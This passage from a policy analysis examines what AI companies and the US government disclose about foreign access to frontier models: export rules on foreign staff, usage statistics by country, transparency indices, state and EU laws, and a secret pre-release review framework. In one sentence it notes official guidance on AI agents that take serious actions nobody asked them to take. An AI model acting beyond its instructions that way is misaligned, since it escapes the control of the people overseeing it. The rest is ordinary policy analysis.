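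According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to model weights is probably a release because the weights are the technology itself. A foreign researcher who works with the weights may therefore need a licence even if a foreign colleague in sales, who only chats with the finished model, does not. Tests of unreleased models are another difficult case. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons could reveal controlled information to the tester, even if the law doesn't control the model.

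The same rules affect the AI companies' customers. An American bank that gives its staff a controlled model could be making deemed exports to its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their foreign staff could use such a model, directly or through internal tools.

The government has sent conflicting signals about foreign staff. The Anthropic order shut them out for two weeks, and officials had reportedly considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at every US lab, until companies objected. Yet a week before the order, a presidential memorandum had offered AI companies help vetting their personnel, which would make it easier to keep foreign staff.

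*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most engineers at American labs from using their employers' best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. A ban could still be very damaging, but nobody can tell how damaging from the share of staff born abroad. The number of foreign persons at each lab would be much more useful, and the labs could supply it.

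### What a report on staff access could contain

Homeland Security News Wire recommends vetting staff according to the sensitivity of their access. A report could follow the same approach. For each level of access, such as copying weights, using unreleased models without safeguards or running weapons tests, it could give:

- the number of staff with that access, and how many are foreign persons
- the number whose access needed an export licence, and how many licences the company held
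- the share of staff who had passed the vetting for that level
- whether the company logs each use and reviews the logs
- the number of confirmed violations, for all staff

Including American staff in the same figures would discourage readers from treating nationality as proof of risk. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who can copy a model's weights are foreign persons, and the company records ten violations. If nationality makes no difference, about seven will involve foreign persons. A report that gave only those seven would make foreign staff look dangerous, even though they broke the rules at the same rate as everyone else. Even a real difference in violation rates could reflect the work people do, because staff who handle the weights every day have more chances to break the rules than those who rarely open them.

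Removing names isn't enough to protect individuals. If a report lists one Iranian citizen with access to the weights, colleagues will know who it is, and a foreign intelligence service might find out. The company could combine countries into larger groups and withhold any figure below ten, but readers can sometimes recover a missing number by subtraction. If a report gives a total of 60 foreign persons, with 45 in one group and 14 in another, the withheld third group must contain one person. The company would need to withhold a second figure or merge the third group with another.

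For most purposes, the report could give the number of people who needed a licence for their access without listing nationalities, since the licence requirement already takes each person's country into account. The employer would keep the named records, and BIS could ask to see them if it had reason to investigate.

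## What AI companies publish about foreign users and partners

No US law appears to require AI companies to tell the public how many foreign users or staff they have. Most of what outsiders know comes from information the companies choose to publish: studies of use by country, rules on who may sign up, reports on banned accounts, accusations against foreign rivals and the names of some partners. Almost none of it includes the number of foreign users, and readers can't combine the figures that do exist.

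### Use by country

In September 2025 Anthropic added geography to its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic reported that the United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of use on Claude.ai, its chat service, which leaves roughly 78 per cent for the rest of the world. India came second, and Anthropic put its share at 5.8 per cent in a later sample of about a million conversations from November 2025.

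Anthropic also compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 2 per cent of the use and 1 per cent of the working-age population would score 2. This is a sensible measure of Claude's popularity in a country, which is what economists want to know. It is less helpful for security, because a few hundred engineers at one military institute could matter a great deal without noticeably changing their country's score.

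OpenAI has a similar dataset called Signals, which it updated in October 2026. *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a sample of ChatGPT messages to rank countries by messages per person. This ranking is a poor guide to total use. A country of 5 million people who send ten messages each would rank above a country of 500 million who send five each, even though the larger country sends fifty times as many messages.

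| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversations | Messages |
| Service | Claude.ai | ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage |
| Period | November 2025, for the India figure | July 2024 to September 2026 |
| Figure for each country | Share of global use, and use relative to working-age population | Rank by messages per person |
| Missing from the country figures | Use through the API | Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
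| Can outsiders download the data? | Yes | Yes |

A conversation might contain one message or fifty, so these figures don't measure the total amount of use. India's share is 5.8 per cent, but Anthropic doesn't publish the total. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found no figure for how many queries Claude receives, and Anthropic said that it couldn't disclose its number of monthly users.

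Even if both companies published shares of the same thing, averaging them could give the wrong combined share. If one company handles 900 million conversations, 5 per cent of them from India, and another handles 100 million, 15 per cent from India, the combined share is 6 per cent, not 10. A higher foreign share also wouldn't show that a company is less careful about whom it serves, since it might have fewer American customers.

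More seriously, both sets of country figures leave out important business channels. The Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were business customers. If they used OpenAI's API or enterprise accounts, none of their activity would appear in the Signals ranking, even under Singapore.

OpenAI also leaves out countries where it doesn't operate and those with too little data, so China's absence isn't evidence that nobody there uses ChatGPT. Some smaller countries are missing from particular series as well. For example, one chart in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* shows the share of messages from older users and has complete estimates for 111 countries. For areas within countries, such as US states, OpenAI publishes figures only where its privacy thresholds allow. This is a reasonable way to protect users, but it makes the places with the fewest users the hardest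 to study.

*Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone download and reuse the Signals data, so outsiders can redo the published charts. But they can't compare the sample with OpenAI's full logs, or find out how many users appear under the wrong country because they hid their location.

### Sign-up rules and banned accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the countries they serve, and Anthropic also publishes its rule against serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. Anyone can read these lists and save a dated copy, which is good evidence of a company's policy at the time. The lists don't show how many people use the services in each country or how well the company enforces its policy.

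Reports on banned accounts give some evidence of enforcement. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began public reporting in February 2024. A network could be one person with three accounts or a government office with hundreds, so the count doesn't show how many people or accounts were involved. OpenAI chooses which cases to describe, and its reports cover what those networks did and often where OpenAI thinks they came from. An increase in the count could therefore mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

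Independent researchers can check a case if the users posted propaganda on social media, because they can find the posts. But if the users only asked ChatGPT to debug some code, nobody outside OpenAI can see the evidence unless the company shares it.

Readers can't tell whether a low number of bans means little misuse or little searching unless they know how hard OpenAI looks for misuse. In 2024, the company pointed to a description of its reviewers, its automated detection systems, and the warnings and suspensions that followed. A year later, its description was much less detailed, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

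### Accusations of copying

American developers also publish, or send to Congress, accounts of distillation by foreign rivals. Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba is the most specific, and works out to an average of around 1,150 exchanges per suspected account. If Anthropic has identified the accounts correctly, this figure measures traffic but not how much Alibaba's models improved, which depends on what the questions were and how Alibaba used the answers.

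Anthropic has the logs, so it is in the best position to notice copying. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with Alibaba and favours tighter controls on China. The claim would be much more convincing if a government laboratory examined the logs and published its own finding, which it could do without revealing any customer's conversations.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. The report's foreword says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had harvested the outputs of leading American models to replicate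 their capabilities.

The inquiry took seven months. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings. The report has a classified annex.

The three companies can explain why American businesses choose Chinese models, but they are unlikely to know how Chinese laboratories trained them. The evidence of copying therefore probably comes mostly from federal agencies and the Chinese developers' rivals. That evidence may still be correct, but the committees' conclusion isn't fully independent of the rivals' accusations, so the two don't count as separate confirmations. A Chinese model's strong performance doesn't prove copying, because Chinese developers also do original research.

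The committees also found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to trace, for the same reasons that an American developer can't tell who uses its open weights abroad.

### Partner lists for restricted models

When a company thinks a model is too dangerous for general release, it may give selected organisations access to it and name some of them. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations had access.

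All 11 named partners are headquartered in the United States, so any foreign partners at launch would have been among the 40 or so unnamed ones. A reader who took the published names as the full list would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that no foreign organisation had access to the model.

The names also reveal little about who uses the model within each organisation. JPMorganChase is an American partner, but it has large offices in India and Britain, so many of its users may be foreign. A launch list also soon goes out of date. For example, about 100 organisations regained access to the later Mythos 5 in June. The same questions apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which offers approved organisations less restrictive cyber safeguards.

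Partner lists are easier to check than most company disclosures because a named partner can confirm or deny that it has access. Unnamed partners and the government's influence over who gets on the list are harder to check.

A company could publish useful totals of its users without naming anyone. Wan and colleagues asked developers whether they gave outsiders special access to their models and, if so, how many users they had in universities, industry, non-profit groups and governments, rounded to one significant figure. Only Amazon and IBM answered adequately. If companies split each of those totals into domestic and foreign users, the public would learn far more about foreign access than it can from a page of corporate logos.

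Even a complete partner list may not show everyone who has a capability. According to the two House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Because anyone can download Zhipu's model, Anthropic's partner list, though still a good record of who has Mythos, is now a poor guide to who has similar capabilities.

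### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have created an index to compare companies' disclosures in a standard way. The latest edition appears to be from December 2025. In it, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

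The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. This looks like a collapse in openness, but much of it comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored:

| Companies scored in 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|
| The nine also scored in 2024 | 49.2 |
| The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) | 21.5 |
| All 13 | 40.7 |

The average score of the nine companies assessed in both years fell by only five or six points, and IBM's and Writer's scores rose sharply. The indicators also changed, with 55 of the 100 in 2025 being new and only nine identical to earlier ones. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter, so a company could have lost points despite publishing the same information in both years.

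Information that individual companies stopped disclosing is better evidence of a decline. Asked who provided its computing power, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 but didn't answer in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

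#### Usage and geography

Companies earned 25 per cent of the available points for usage data, one of the lowest results in the index. The five indicators cover where the developer can observe use, how much use there is, what people use the model for, how long the company keeps data, and use by country. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI earned no points on any of the five.

Anthropic's Economic Index earned it three points, including the one for geography. Anthropic earned none for its monthly users, the split between consumers and businesses, or its five largest business customers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no points for any of those items, for use by country, or for its largest government contracts.

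OpenAI's zero for geography is out of date, because the researchers scored the company before it launched Signals. OpenAI would probably get the point today, since the rules accept country figures that are "incomplete or vague". Each point is all or nothing, so a company that publishes a rough ranking can get the same credit as one that publishes total use for every country.

A company can also score highly without having the information, because a developer generally earns a point if it says that it lacks the information and names whoever has it. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, earned all five points for usage data, yet no company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. A regulator can use these disclosures to decide whom to ask next, but the public can't learn from them how many foreign users there are.

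None of the index's 100 indicators covers a customer's ultimate parent company, so a developer could score 100 and still have a thousand Chinese-owned customers without disclosing them. The index is a good test of whether companies answer general questions about their models, but it wasn't designed to measure foreign access.

### What existing AI laws make companies publish

The main laws on frontier developers require more publication than before, but almost none of it concerns who uses the models.

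California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. With each new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of their risk assessments. The Act doesn't require them to publish customers' names, countries or owners.

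Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model, the developer might therefore have no duty under this law to report the theft until it led to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same general approach. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, but neither law requires a public count of foreign users.

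The European Union's AI Act makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model, but the summary doesn't cover who has access to the model. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires these developers to publish little else, although regulators can see more. Developers can show they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. This is closer to a report on foreign access than anything in California's law, but it goes to officials and doesn't cover ordinary sales.

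The Code encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies they assessed had signed in full and xAI had signed in part. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, but the Code was too new to have caused the difference. More likely, companies that already published more were also more willing to sign.

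### Are the companies right to keep quiet?

Companies mostly say that the information they withhold is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google was more specific. It said that figures on computing power could help rivals or attackers work out how it builds its models, and that some kinds of use are complicated to measure.

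These reasons are much stronger for some facts than for others. OpenAI's sales staff could use a list of Anthropic's largest customers to find potential customers. The number of business customers with a parent company in each country would be far less useful to them, especially if Anthropic combined countries with only a few customers. Companies that sell through resellers do face the measurement problem, but they can still report what they know and the share of use they can't trace.

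Companies can reasonably keep some partners' names private for security, since an attacker might want to know which hospital or power company is still fixing its software. That doesn't justify withholding the number of partners or how many are foreign. Companies seem able to discuss security in general terms when someone asks a precise question. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they prevent theft of their model weights. Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed this for the first time because of the index.

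Anthropic gave a different reason for not ranking the outside products that use Claude: "It is unclear how this relates to AI safety." That was a fair reply to a general question about popular products, but it is less persuasive for foreign access, because a company that Anthropic bans can still use Claude through an app or a reseller.

Companies may also have an unstated reason for not disclosing this information. A developer that reported 500 Chinese-owned customers would probably face a congressional hearing, while a competitor that reported nothing would not, so even a company that favours openness has good reason to wait for others to go first. The same scrutiny makes the information more valuable to the public, because Congress is already deciding whether such sales should continue.

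IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, is some evidence that a company can publish far more than its competitors and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which often want to know how a supplier built its model before they buy, whereas few ChatGPT subscribers would pay more for a list of OpenAI's largest customers. Developers that depend on consumers therefore have little commercial reason to disclose this kind of information, and they can stop publishing voluntary disclosures whenever the numbers reflect badly on them.

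## Classification, unpublished rules and access for foreign governments

A company willing to publish everything about its foreign users might still be unable to, because the government controls some of the facts. Officials can classify information or decline to publish it, and they have done both since June 2026, when President Trump ordered a new system for reviewing powerful models before release. Outsiders still don't know whether that system lets American developers share their models with allied governments.

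### How classification removes facts from a report

The basic American rules on classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Officials may classify a fact only if it falls into one of several categories, such as intelligence sources, foreign relations or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. An authorised official must also conclude that releasing it could damage national security, and mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how serious the damage could be. The order forbids officials to classify something just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but the official who decides often works for the agency that would be embarrassed.

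The order also presumes that disclosing information a foreign government gave in confidence would cause damage, so an official who receives a confidential British test result needs little other reason to keep it secret. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. For example, they could classify a table of twenty chip sales even if the separate notice of each sale was unclassified.

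When Congress requires a report on a sensitive subject, it often asks for an unclassified main text and allows a classified annex that only certain people may read. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), five Democratic senators sent a letter in August 2026 about how the government reviews AI models, and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex only if necessary. The agency that writes the report usually decides what goes in each part.

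To read a classified annex, a person must normally hold a security clearance at the right level and need to know the contents for their work. Members of Congress get access because they hold elected office, without the background investigation that their staff must pass. Committees usually keep the document in a secure room, and a member who isn't on the committee may need the committee's permission to read it.

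Members who have read an annex can question officials about it in a closed hearing or change an agency's budget, but they can't easily explain their reasons to voters or to colleagues who haven't read it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, though their own chamber can still punish them. Their staff have no such protection if they speak to a reporter. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records.

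Readers of a report's public version can't see the facts in its classified annex, and often can't tell how much they are missing. The November 2026 House report on Chinese AI models has a classified annex, which might contain the best evidence that Chinese companies copied American models, or serious doubts that they did, or very little. Readers can also mistake a missing entry for a zero.

When officials change what they withhold, annual reports can become hard to compare. Suppose ten foreign governments have early access to restricted models in one year, and the annual report names eight of them. The next year fourteen have access, but officials put seven in the annex. The public list shrinks from eight to seven, although the number of governments with access has risen by 40 per cent.

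Model testing may also have become less visible to the public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), says the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. This came days after Trump signed the June order. Anyone counting CAISI's public reports would think that testing had stopped, even if the government was testing more models than before.

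### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

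By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government would see a model before anyone else outside the company. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of models. It also doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public how many models the government reviewed, what it decided or who got early access.

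The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the concern that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard. Because the test is classified, few people outside the agency could notice a mistake. The Federation wants the government to use federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

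### What is known about the framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Officials discussed it with leading AI companies the next day. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies not invited to the meetings had to guess what it contained.

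The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but doesn't require the same for the framework, so keeping the whole framework private appears to be a choice. An official who classifies a document must have a permitted reason and normally sets a date or event that will end the classification, but an agency can leave an unclassified document unpublished without doing either. A journalist could request the framework from the Treasury or another agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency could claim an exemption, for example to protect companies' secrets.

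Some of the framework's contents leaked. The right-hand column of this table comes from people who described them to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | Published order | Reported framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
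| Are open models covered? | Not mentioned | No |
| Who carries out the review? | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| How is a model protected during review? | "Appropriate" security and nondisclosure requirements | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Who counts as a trusted partner? | Developers and the government choose together | Unclear |
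| Can a foreign government be one? | Not mentioned | Unclear |

The logs matter most for foreign access. If they record everyone who uses a model during the review, they should include the company's foreign staff, whose use of internal models is otherwise visible only to their employer. But the logs would cover only 30 days and only companies that volunteer. The framework also excludes open models, so it won't help anyone trace the foreign users who are hardest to identify.

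Critics from both parties want to see the framework. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the chip approvals, called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). More than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Two Democratic senators then asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

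Since October the government has published material on related subjects. On 16 October three agencies, including the NSA, released ten recommended practices for handling AI agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for a separate voluntary accord with six companies, including one to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These releases suggest that officials can discuss AI security and voluntary commitments publicly when they want to. As of early December, there were no reports that the framework itself had been released.

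That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress after winning the November elections (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the framework. The White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, but a committee that obtained an unclassified copy could probably publish it. The confidentiality clause in export law shouldn't apply, because the framework isn't a licence file.

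### Who chooses the early users?

The order describes the choice of trusted partners as joint, but in July two people told CNBC that the White House was dictating which organisations could use the latest models. CNBC's report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), quotes a White House official who denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

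Two earlier cases make the denial hard to accept in full. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations that the government had approved by name. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Neither case shows that officials picked OpenAI's partners, but including one they opposed would have been risky two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its models.

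One of CNBC's sources also said that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would approve the companies that get early access. This would be a surprising extension of its job, because the order created it as a cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and dealt with the choice of partners separately. The claim comes from one anonymous source, so it deserves less weight than the Lutnick letter.

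The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank firmly opposed to the administration, imagines the government giving early access to the Republican National Committee but refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell favouritism from an honest security decision. Likewise, if a German hospital got access and a French one didn't, neither could find out which rule made the difference.

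### Models that companies never release

The order ties the government's access to a planned release. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that this leaves out the most capable models, which developers use internally for months before anyone outside learns of them. The institute, a think tank that supports Trump, estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The June export order had a similar gap because it named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff could have lost access to both and still been free to use a better successor.

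The order lets developers ask about models "under development", so officials could interpret it more broadly. But Axios' sources said officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which supports the institute's reading. Under that reading, a company that never plans to release a model might have nothing to submit. The institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which hadn't released any model.

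The institute suggests that the administration extend the voluntary framework to internal models, require companies to hand those models over for testing, or have companies report regularly on their best ones, for instance every month. The reports would include test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use and security weaknesses. They would go to agencies such as the NSA, so the public would learn nothing directly. They wouldn't necessarily include the number of foreign staff with access, even though the institute gives untrusted employees as one of its main reasons for concern.

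Companies can fairly object to immediate disclosure because they train many experimental versions of their models. A duty to submit every version that outperformed the last could overwhelm officials with paperwork and give spies another place to steal from. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Regular reports on capabilities and access would carry less of this risk than submitting copies of the models.

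### May developers share models with foreign governments?

In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress says the unpublished framework leaves several matters unresolved, including whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios couldn't establish the answer. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the United Kingdom didn't respond.

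Suppose OpenAI wants a British government institute to test a new covered model. If the framework doesn't deal with foreign governments, OpenAI may be free to share the model whenever it likes, and US officials might have no record. If Britain can be a trusted partner, its testers would have to wait while the US government had access first, but US officials would know about the British access and have a say in it. If the framework bars foreign governments until the public release, British testers could find dangerous flaws only after the model was already public.

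Participation is voluntary, so a developer could in theory ignore any of these rules. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order against Anthropic as a reminder that governments can also compel companies to provide what they otherwise offer voluntarily.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, and that some people in the UK feared only Washington would review frontier models in future. This is weak evidence about the framework, because Anthropic may have had commercial or practical reasons, and one company's refusal doesn't show that the rules prevent others from agreeing.

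### What foreign governments are known to have

#### Testing in Britain and the European Union

Britain's access is the best documented. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in October 2025, and that British officials said developers had provided "deep system access". The institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

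The public therefore knows that the tests happen, why they happen, and some of the results, but the more sensitive results may not be published. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Granados Hernández attributes the institute's close relationship with the US government to Britain's membership in Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Findings that governments share as intelligence probably won't appear in a public report.

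Counting a testing team as an ordinary user would also be misleading. A British scientist who spends two weeks looking for flaws may see a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but a ministry that uses the same model every day can do far more with it over a year.

RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office published powers to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, whereas the American threshold is classified. But developers have been reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. Publishing these powers shows what officials may ask for, but not how much access they have had.

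#### Use by allies

Governments may also want to use restricted models to protect their own networks. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations after Anthropic restored Fable 5. De Mooy notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing these roughly 100 organisations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an allied defence ministry would qualify.

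SC Magazine UK also says that Fable returned after Anthropic introduced nationality checks, but Anthropic's published commitments didn't include any. Readers can't resolve the contradiction without seeing the terms Anthropic and the government agreed on.

Joint military training is harder to assess. In May 2023 the British government announced that Britain, Australia and the United States had exchanged AI models during a joint trial of drones and ground vehicles. Allies therefore share some military AI in trials and sometimes publicise it. But those models were specialised for detecting and tracking targets, so the trial isn't evidence that allied forces train with restricted frontier models.

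A presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes such use more likely because it directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to American national security staff. If staff use a model at a joint exercise, an allied officer might read its answers on a shared screen without having an account, a licence or a place on a partner list. A report that counted only accounts would miss this access. Exercise records might include it, but the armed forces have good reasons to classify many of those records.

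#### Chips for the Gulf states

The chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are partly public. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. G42's limit is about 7 per cent of the 500,000 chips a year in the May 2025 plan for the Emirates, if that plan counts similar chips. The announcement mentioned "rigorous" security and reporting requirements but didn't set them out.

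Those requirements determine who can use the chips after delivery. The same number of chips at a campus in Abu Dhabi could serve the Emirati government, American cloud companies or customers in a third country. Someone who knows the number but not the requirements can't judge how much access the Emirati government has gained.

The State Department has published the text of a broader agreement, a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that the United States and nine partners, including the Emirates but not Saudi Arabia, signed in November 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The promises are general, which may have made them easy to publish. VOA's account mentions no chip quantities or rights to use particular models.

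| Arrangement | What is public | What is secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| British testing | Its purpose, the companies involved and some findings | Whether the US framework restricts it |
| EU testing | The AI Office's legal powers | How much access developers give in practice |
| Mythos 5 users | The approximate number of approved organisations | The selection criteria |
| Gulf chip approvals, November 2025 | The buyers and the maximum quantities | The detailed security conditions |
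| Supply-chain declaration, November 2026 | The signatories and the wording | Whether signatories get better access to chips or models |

### Which facts need to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Suppose the NSA checks whether a model can break into the software that runs power stations, using real flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing those tests would give attackers a list of targets, and publishing detailed results would show them which model to steal. Developers could also train their models on the questions, which would make the test useless. The government should keep this material classified, at least until someone has fixed the flaws.

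Whether to publish the threshold for covering a model is harder to decide. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect because a key's length is easy to measure and reveals little to an adversary, whereas a precise cyber threshold could reveal what the NSA fears most, and a developer could keep a model just below it. But the government could publish the general abilities that lead to a review, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. Anthropic and the British institute already discuss models' abilities in those terms.

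Secrecy about procedure is much harder to defend. An adversary gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review can last, who makes the decision or how a developer can appeal. De Mooy argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. I would make an exception for a model that the public doesn't yet know about. If the government announced that it had restricted such a model, foreign spies would learn that it was worth stealing, so delaying the announcement would be sensible. This reason for delay doesn't apply to a public model, because millions of users notice a restriction within hours.

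Intelligence about foreign users deserves strong protection. If an American report revealed that a Chinese military laboratory was secretly renting chips in Malaysia, the laboratory might work out who had told the Americans. If the Americans had learned the same fact from an ordinary invoice, publishing it need not expose a source. Officials may still want to withhold it. If they published only the cases they had learned about from invoices, an adversary could compare the list with its own activities and see which ones the Americans had probably missed.

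Governments also negotiate more freely in private, and an Arab state may not want Beijing to know what it gave up in return for American chips. These are good reasons to keep the talks and some of the terms secret, but weaker reasons to withhold the total number of chips after a deal is signed, especially when the buyers want publicity for their new data centres.

Secrecy can also harm relations with allies. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said trusted partners should be "included in the process" so they apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. An ally can't apply similar standards if it doesn't know the rules. It also can't plan around American models if it might lose access overnight, as foreign users did in June. The five senators warned in August that unpredictable restrictions could push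 governments and businesses towards Chinese models. RUSI makes the same argument and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

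## What annual reports on arms transfers and military training have achieved

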